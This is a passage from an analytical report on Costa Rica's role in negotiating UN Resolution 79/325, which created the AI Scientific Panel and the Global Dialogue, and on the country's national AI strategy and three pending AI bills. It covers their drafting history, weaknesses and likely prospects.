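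Successive drafts excluded military AI more strictly. The elements paper did not exclude it, and the second revision noted only that the Compact itself dealt with the non-military domain. In the third revision, the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* of 24 June, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI and does not touch military development or use. The fourth, the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* of 17 July, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly adopted that wording. Under the third revision, the panel might have argued that the resolution's focus did not prevent it from studying a military question, but the final text leaves much less room for that argument.

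Global Partners Digital had warned in June that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The resolution does not specify how the panel should treat a facial-recognition system that both police forces and armies buy. The panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), leaves out military applications, autonomous weapons, and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks.

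This was an awkward result for Costa Rica, which was calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons in separate talks while its ambassador drafted a text that excluded them. Chan-Valverde probably had little choice, because the Compact was already limited to non-military matters and military powers could have refused to join a consensus on anything broader. But diplomats working on autonomous weapons now cannot turn to the UN's scientific panel for evidence about them.

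### What the dialogue should lead to

Governments also disagreed about whether the dialogue should end in a negotiated text. The second revision provided for a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact, which is due at the Assembly session opening in September 2027. The third called for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance before the review. That idea was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), and the fourth revision replaced it with a negotiated declaration.

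The adopted text is weaker still. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, in 2027, will hold consultations to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the review. CADE considers this the most significant change from the fourth revision. The Group of 77 had wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue", so it seems to have lost on this point but gained something on nominations. The two changes may have been a trade or responses to separate objections.

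### Resolution 79/325

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), creates a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General must publish criteria, hold an open call and recommend members for their expertise while balancing regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, which the second revision of the draft had only encouraged. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

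The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days each year alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution schedules the 2026 meeting alongside the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which the UN's telecommunications agency runs, and the 2027 meeting alongside a forum on science and technology in New York. The agenda can include the safety of AI systems, human rights, open-source models, compatibility between national rules, and help for countries that lack computing power or skills. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary.

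Neither body can make rules for states or companies. The UN Secretariat has to support them "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions.

The United States could have forced a vote on the AI resolution but let it pass by consensus. At the same meeting, it forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The consensus on AI was therefore a real achievement, at least on that day.

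The Group of 77 thanked both ambassadors for their "steady guidance", and *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's foreign ministry, described their leadership as key to the agreement. Diplomats routinely thank facilitators, and Spain was praising its own ambassador, so a better sign of their skill is that they abandoned several of their own proposals and still produced a text that nobody blocked. It is unclear how much Chan-Valverde and Gómez each contributed, since they signed their letters and presented the drafts together. Some of the compromises may also have come from Kenya, which negotiated and offered bridging proposals on behalf of the Group of 77.

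### The first year

Governments launched the dialogue at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, while the Secretary-General invited candidates for the panel, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) reports that more than 2,600 people applied or were nominated.

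When the list of 40 experts came to the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who its delegate said had a role in managing a state-owned bank.

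Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The panel has two members from the United States, despite the US government's opposition, and two from China. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The report describes an evidence dilemma in which governments need evidence to make decisions about AI but may not have it until it is too late to act. It also finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

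One finding directly relevant to countries like Costa Rica is that most states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so they depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. A shared scientific report is most useful to such governments. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel plans briefs on subjects such as child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

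The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). In their summary, the co-chairs stress that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI, as well as access to it. Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening, even though the resolution excludes military AI from the agenda.

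*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in written submissions before the Geneva meeting, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part at working level, through an adviser from the White House science office. At a later discussion among AI policy specialists, several saw the meeting as a first real opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract.

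Costa Rica led the negotiation of the resolution but has been much less visible since its adoption. When the panel was appointed, Spain's delegate spoke for both countries and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting in Spain. Spain has a scientist on the panel and has helped to fund it. Costa Rica is not among the named donors and has no expert on the panel, although Brazil, Chile, Mexico, and Saint Kitts and Nevis do. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a Costa Rican expert would not have represented the government.

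### Independence, money and access

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden have questioned the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, note that the panel's preliminary report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and does not declare the members' interests. They also object that it presents a broad consensus instead of showing disagreements, and that it relies heavily on evidence from AI developers despite warning about companies that assess their own systems. Dignum is not an opponent of the panel, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

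Part of the problem is the resolution itself, which requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures and sets up no committee to review them. It does call for voluntary contributions to be public, but a list of donors without amounts meets that standard only minimally.

Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the panel's reports, as they do the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they approve line by line. The resolution lets the Assembly hear from the co-chairs and give its views, but it does not give governments a right to approve the text. The panel says it had full discretion over the content of its first report.

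A more basic weakness is the lack of funding. The UN's advisory body had also proposed a global AI fund to reduce inequalities between countries, but the resolution does not create one. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, warns that the gap between the leading AI powers and developing countries will widen without firm commitments to financing, training and knowledge transfer. Accepting a resolution without the fund was a large concession for the Group of 77, which called capacity-building its first priority.

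Rahimi-Midani, a Costa Rican-Iranian environmental scientist, also criticises the co-facilitators for inviting civil society, universities and industry to the talks only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The UN's timeline also shows two sessions, a consultation in February and an information session in April, although outside groups could send written submissions in February too. The dialogue itself has been more open. More than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part in Geneva, but Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates it only partly open to civil society.

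Defenders of the resolution say that any agreement is hard to reach. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) calls it a timely and substantive step when consensus is "elusive". The European Union's delegate said the resolution showed that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology. The drafts give this defence some support, because the plan for a negotiated resolution on AI governance met resistance and the co-facilitators had to weaken that plan twice to get a text adopted.

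It is less clear that consensus justified weakening the text, since the United States withdrew its support within six months anyway. A stronger text might have passed by majority vote in August 2025, with a handful of states against. But a vote could also have divided the states that later outvoted the United States by 117 to 2, because the European Union put the panel's scientific independence first, while many developing countries wanted governments to have more say over it.

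The resolution's modest text also leaves the dialogue's future uncertain. It provides for annual meetings but schedules them only for 2026 and 2027. Some specialists in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues take this to mean that the dialogue has a mandate for just one more session. The panel's members serve until February 2029. Governments can decide whether to continue both bodies when they review the Compact.

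## The national AI strategy and the bills to regulate AI

As of late 2026, Costa Rica has no AI law, though it helped negotiate a UN framework for AI governance. The government relies on its national AI strategy (ENIA), and three bills to regulate AI are pending in the Legislative Assembly.

### A strategy without legal force

Marlon Ávalos Elizondo, director of research and innovation at MICITT, wrote the ministry's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (ENIA, 2024). Its acknowledgements include the data protection agency, the central bank, the council of university rectors, a children's rights foundation and three business chambers. In the foreword, the minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, accurately calls the ENIA a public policy document. It sets out what the government intends to do, but a company that ignores it breaks no law, and it gives job applicants rejected by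 an algorithm no right to an explanation.

The measures are in a separate document, MICITT's *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Costa Rica 2024-2027* (2025), last revised in August 2025. It covers seven areas: ethical and responsible AI, regional and business development, research, AI in government, training, digital infrastructure and international leadership. Each measure has an indicator, usually with a baseline, a target and a responsible body. The plan has no budget column, so it does not show whether an agency has the money to do what it has promised. In August 2025, several agencies, including the planning ministry and the state electricity company, ICE, had not yet formalised their part.

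### From baseline to target

One of the first measures is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a product under official supervision before the full rules apply to it. The expected result is a working sandbox, but the indicator is only a management model for one, so MICITT's research directorate, which is responsible for it, could meet the target by writing a document. The baseline is zero and the deadline is 2025.

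The gap is wider for computing power. The expected result is that the country installs computing infrastructure for AI, but the target is one pre-feasibility study by 2027, which the government could complete without buying any processors. The baseline is again zero, and MICITT is responsible.

Under a more substantial measure, MICITT was to design a way in 2026 to check whether AI developers and deployers follow ethical and technical standards. It was then to evaluate ten institutions that year and ten more in 2027. Because no law backed the measure, MICITT could report failures but not punish them.

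Some of the projects in the plan could affect people's lives considerably. ICE is to combine judicial police data with other sources to profile cantons (local districts) and make short-term forecasts of homicides. It aims to analyse 30% of cantons in 2026 and 65% in 2027. By 2027, the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, is to finish models that predict illness. The water utility was to start using AI in 2025 to recruit staff.

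The plan also lists some projects twice, so adding up its targets overstates what the government has promised. A scheme to supply technology to 100 farm producers a year appears under two areas, and several of the social security fund's projects appear twice within the same area.

The plan is vaguest on international leadership, the part closest to Costa Rica's diplomacy. The targets for all four indicators are still "to be defined". MICITT is responsible for them, with the foreign trade ministry as its partner for some. This part doesn't mention the foreign ministry, which conducted the UN negotiations, although MICITT revised the plan in the month when the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel. The strategy includes an ambition to influence global AI governance, but Costa Rica's work at the UN seems to have developed largely separately from it.

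A new government took office in May 2026, with more than a year of the strategy left. It is unclear how many of the 2025 targets agencies had met by then, or whether the new government has formally kept the plan. MICITT has continued to work on AI in public services, and in November it was developing a virtual assistant to guide people through government procedures from 2027 (Umaña Rojas, 2026, *Micitt desarrolla un asistente con IA que le guiaría en trámites públicos*). The assistant fits the strategy's general aims, but the August 2025 plan includes chatbots only for individual agencies. The project therefore suggests continued interest in AI, but is weaker evidence that the government is following the plan.

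### Three overlapping bills

The three bills have similar provisions in many areas, and all now give MICITT the leading role. They differ mainly in how much they would regulate and what would happen to violators. SUTEL, which appears in the table, is the telecommunications regulator.

| | 23.771 | 23.919 | 24.484 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest text | September 2024 | Substitute text under consultation in March 2025 | October 2025 |
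| Scope | Development and use of AI in Costa Rica | Anyone who researches, develops, supplies or uses AI in the country | AI supplied or operated in the country, and foreign activity with significant effects there |
| Regulator | MICITT, with technical advice from SUTEL | MICITT for policy, a new commission for approvals | MICITT |
| Risk categories | Four, from unacceptable to minimal | High-risk certificate for projects declared of public interest | High risk defined in the bill, other categories left to regulations |
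| Enforcement | No penalties of its own | Commission can suspend systems whose harm cannot be mitigated | Fines, temporary bans and compulsory audits |
| Last known stage | On the plenary agenda since October 2024 | Before the science and technology committee | Committee approved the substitute text |

### The bill that ChatGPT drafted

Vanessa de Paul Castro Mora and four other deputies filed the *Ley de regulación de la inteligencia artificial en Costa Rica* (expediente 23.771) on 30 May 2023. Castro Mora explained in the bill that they had developed it with ChatGPT-4, and she included the prompt. It told the model to think like a lawyer and legislative adviser, use technical vocabulary, take the 1949 constitution into account and ask about anything it was unsure of. The deputies left the generated parts unaltered. They said they wanted to open a discussion and find out whether the country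 needed to regulate AI.

The bill was a reasonable way to start a discussion but a poor draft law. One article only lists things that the telecommunications law "could" contain. The introduction takes its statistics from unnamed "recent reports". The bill also attributes the principle of human dignity to Article 1 of the constitution, but that article defines Costa Rica as a democratic, free and independent republic. Dignity appears in Article 33, on equality.

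The original bill would have created a regulator, the Autoridad Reguladora de Inteligencia Artificial, with technical and operational autonomy. Developers would have had to register their systems, with details of their purpose, algorithms and security measures. High-risk systems would have needed an impact assessment first. The bill provided for "proportional and dissuasive" penalties but did not specify amounts.

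The Assembly's science and technology committee rewrote the bill. Seven deputies signed the committee's report of 12 September 2024, Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley de regulación de la inteligencia artificial en Costa Rica* (2024). The new text drops the separate regulator and makes MICITT responsible for registering, supervising and auditing AI systems. MICITT must ask SUTEL for a technical opinion on matters within SUTEL's remit, and must give reasons of public order or national interest if it departs from that opinion.

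The committee also added four levels of risk that closely follow the European Union's AI Act. The text bans systems that manipulate behaviour or exploit people's vulnerabilities, along with emotion recognition at work and real-time categorisation of people. High-risk systems, such as those in medical devices and power grids, must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human supervision and cybersecurity. Chatbots and deepfakes require disclosure. Spam filters and video games face no specific restrictions.

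Another article undermines this scheme by obliging developers and users of AI systems to assess the effects on human rights before putting them into operation, with no exception for low-risk systems. Read literally, it would require a shop to send MICITT and SUTEL a report before turning on a spam filter. The article on penalties only refers to existing law on damages, so a company that broke one of the bans without causing provable harm might face no consequences. The text still contains the mistake about Article 1 of the constitution.

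The bill went on the agenda of the full Assembly on 23 October 2024, still without a report from the Assembly's own lawyers. The constitution requires the Assembly to hear public universities on bills that directly concern them. One of these universities, the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica, replied in August 2025 with its *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.771* (2025), but the request it was answering dated from 8 October 2024, before the bill reached the full Assembly.

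### A commission to promote AI

Expediente 23.919, a bill from October 2023, would promote AI more than restrain it. The substitute text quoted in Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica's *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.919* (2025) has 48 articles. It would declare AI to be of public interest and create an inter-agency commission under MICITT, with nine members representing five ministries, the university rectors, scientists, the data protection agency and CAMTIC, the chamber of technology companies.

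The commission would have 29 functions, including implementing the ENIA, adopting a code of ethics, setting up test environments, keeping a register of projects and taking measures to prevent AI from displacing workers. It would also approve high-risk certificates for AI projects declared of public interest. A separate ethical, technical and scientific committee would examine projects first, and those declared of public interest or high risk could not go ahead without its opinion.

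This is a lot to ask of a body that would ordinarily meet once a month. Giving CAMTIC a vote is also awkward, because it would help decide on projects that might belong to its members or their competitors. The commission would benefit from industry knowledge, but CAMTIC could provide that without a vote.

### The bill with fines

Expediente 24.484 started out in 2024 as a bill mainly about the use of AI in public administration. That September, Sancho Rivera (2024), an adviser to the Assembly, gave it a fairly harsh review in *Informe Jurídico AL-DEST-IJU-306-2024*. The bill contained prohibitions but no penalties and no authority to enforce them. It was meant to apply to people in other countries, against whom Costa Rica could do almost nothing. Its ban on biometric identification was so broad that, taken to the extreme, it would have outlawed unlocking a phone with a fingerprint. It also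 included no estimate of what implementation would cost.

The committee answered several of these criticisms in the substitute text it approved on 23 October 2025, the *Ley para la implementación de sistemas de inteligencia artificial (IA)* (Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica, 2025). The law would still apply to foreign companies whose activities have significant effects in Costa Rica, but officials would have to interpret this provision narrowly. People would gain the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system that makes important decisions, to receive an explanation and to challenge the result.

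High-risk systems are those that could harm fundamental rights, safety or health, or decisively affect access to things such as jobs, justice and education. Only these systems would need MICITT to evaluate and authorise them in advance. ICE's homicide forecasts and the water utility's recruitment system would probably both count as high-risk.

The text prohibits social scoring by the state, subliminal manipulation aimed at vulnerable groups, and court decisions made by machines without effective human involvement. It no longer includes a blanket ban on biometrics. It still defines real-time biometric identification, but no article uses the definition, so the bill does not specifically restrict facial recognition by the police.

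Fines range from one to five base salaries for minor infringements, six to ten for serious ones and eleven to fifteen for very serious ones. The base salary, an official unit for calculating fines, was worth 462,200 colones in 2025, so the maximum fine is about 6.9 million colones, or roughly $14,000. The EU's act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Costa Rican fine would be negligible for a large technology company, which might care more about MICITT's power to ban a system from the country temporarily.

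Much of the bill would depend on regulations that the government would have eighteen months to write. These would set the risk categories, the evaluation procedure and the documents that companies must provide. The committee still has not given a cost estimate. It would allow MICITT to pay for the work from its ordinary budget, and would put the income from fines towards supervision and training.

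### The copyright clause

The same rewrite removed a ban on training AI systems on protected works without the authors' permission, along with three related provisions. The removal attracted little attention until a year later, when Debrús Jiménez (2026), in *Derechos de autor frente a la IA en pañales*, reported that the committee had deleted the only copyright protection against AI that the Assembly had discussed. According to the headline, the committee made the change at MICITT's request.

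MICITT's reasons are not clear. One possible reason is the substitute text's principle that authors' rights must be balanced against the public interest in education, research and access to knowledge. Legislators may also have doubted that Costa Rica could enforce a permission rule against companies that train their models abroad, which was the adviser's general complaint about the original bill. Neither explanation comes from a ministry statement.

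The Costa Rican Book Chamber strongly objects to the change. Its representative, Óscar Castillo, said the change violates copyright law and international agreements, according to *Derechos de autor de los escritores* (Debrús Jiménez, 2026). The chamber complains that nobody consulted it. It plans to ask all the parties in the Assembly for hearings and may go to the Constitutional Chamber, the court that rules on whether laws are constitutional.

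If existing law already forbids this use of books, as Castillo argues, the deletion may matter less than it seems, because the ban would remain without an AI law to repeat it. Authors would still lose an explicit rule, which is easier to rely on in court. Costa Rica also has no working organisation that collects fees for written works. An association founded in 2012 to do so never collected anything, whereas musicians do receive payments when businesses play their music. A company that wanted to pay Costa Rican writers for training data would have to find them one by one.

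### Whether to pass a law now

In its report on 23.771, the science committee argues that companies should not be left to regulate themselves, and that computer-crime provisions from 2012 do not adequately cover uses of AI such as manipulating public opinion before an election. A better argument for regulation is that, under the government's own plans, public bodies are introducing systems that sort patients, job applicants and insurance claims, while the ENIA gives the people affected no new way to contest the results. General law on discrimination and data protection covers some of these cases, but people can use it only if they know a machine was involved.

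The objections are mostly about the drafting and who would be in charge. In replies to the committee's consultation on bill 23.771, summarised by the Legislative Assembly, SUTEL asked that any AI law be fully consistent with existing rules in sectors that use the technology, such as telecommunications. This was more a warning about overlap than outright opposition, and the final text gives SUTEL a role. The economy ministry found parts of the bill too general and imprecise. MICITT welcomed the powers the bill would give it but asked the deputies to name a source of funding, which the committee's text does not do.

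The Instituto Tecnológico is concerned about academic freedom. Its lawyers advised it to oppose bill 23.771 because MICITT might interfere in university teaching and research. They said bill 23.919 does not directly violate university autonomy, but warned against using it to restrict AI in research projects. An explicit exemption for academic research would address most of this concern without weakening the rules for systems that affect the public.

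The position of business is harder to establish. The committee consulted the Chamber of Industries, CAMTIC and the main federation of business chambers, but its report summarises no reply from any of them. However, in September 2026 a chamber for blockchain and AI companies proposed a framework law to give clear rules for AI, blockchain and digital assets (Murillo, 2026, *Cámara tecnológica propone ley para regular IA y criptoactivos en Costa Rica*).

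There is still a reasonable business case against copying the EU. The EU's risk levels come with long lists of covered uses, technical standards and specialised authorities in 27 countries. Expediente 23.771 adopts the levels but almost none of the rest, so companies would have to guess what "high-quality data" means and officials would have to guess how to check it. Compliance would be hardest for small local firms, while a foreign supplier might decide that the market was too small to be worth the trouble.

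Expediente 24.484 is the best of the three on this point because it reserves prior approval for high-risk systems. Its main weakness is that it makes MICITT the regulator. MICITT promotes AI, runs the national strategy and is building an assistant for public services, and under this bill it would also judge whether high-risk systems were safe enough to use. The bill requires independent audits as part of the evaluation, which helps, but the final decision would still belong to a ministry with a stake in the technology's success. The autonomous authority in ChatGPT's draft would have avoided this conflict, though nobody has calculated what it would have cost.

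People outside the Assembly have also been pressing for rules. In August 2026, citizens submitted a proposal on AI and robotics that aims to protect human dignity and reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) (Murillo, 2026, *Presentan proyecto de ley para gobernanza de IA y robótica*). It appears to be connected with Alygn, an initiative led by technology entrepreneur Tania Lea Aizenman Sánchez and former deputy Cynthia Córdoba. *Ticas impulsan iniciativa para que IA esté al servicio de la humanidad* (Murillo, 2026) profiled them both earlier that month. Shortly after the proposal was submitted, specialists at a national forum called for up-to-date governance of AI (Murillo, 2026, *Panel*).

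Under Article 119 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, a bill lapses four calendar years after its introduction unless two-thirds of all deputies, or 38 of the 57, vote to extend the deadline. Expediente 23.771 therefore expires at the end of May 2027, 23.919 in October 2027, and 24.484 in 2028. Costa Rican deputies cannot serve consecutive terms, so everyone who signed the committee's report on 23.771 left the Assembly in the spring of 2026, and new deputies would have to take up any of the bills.
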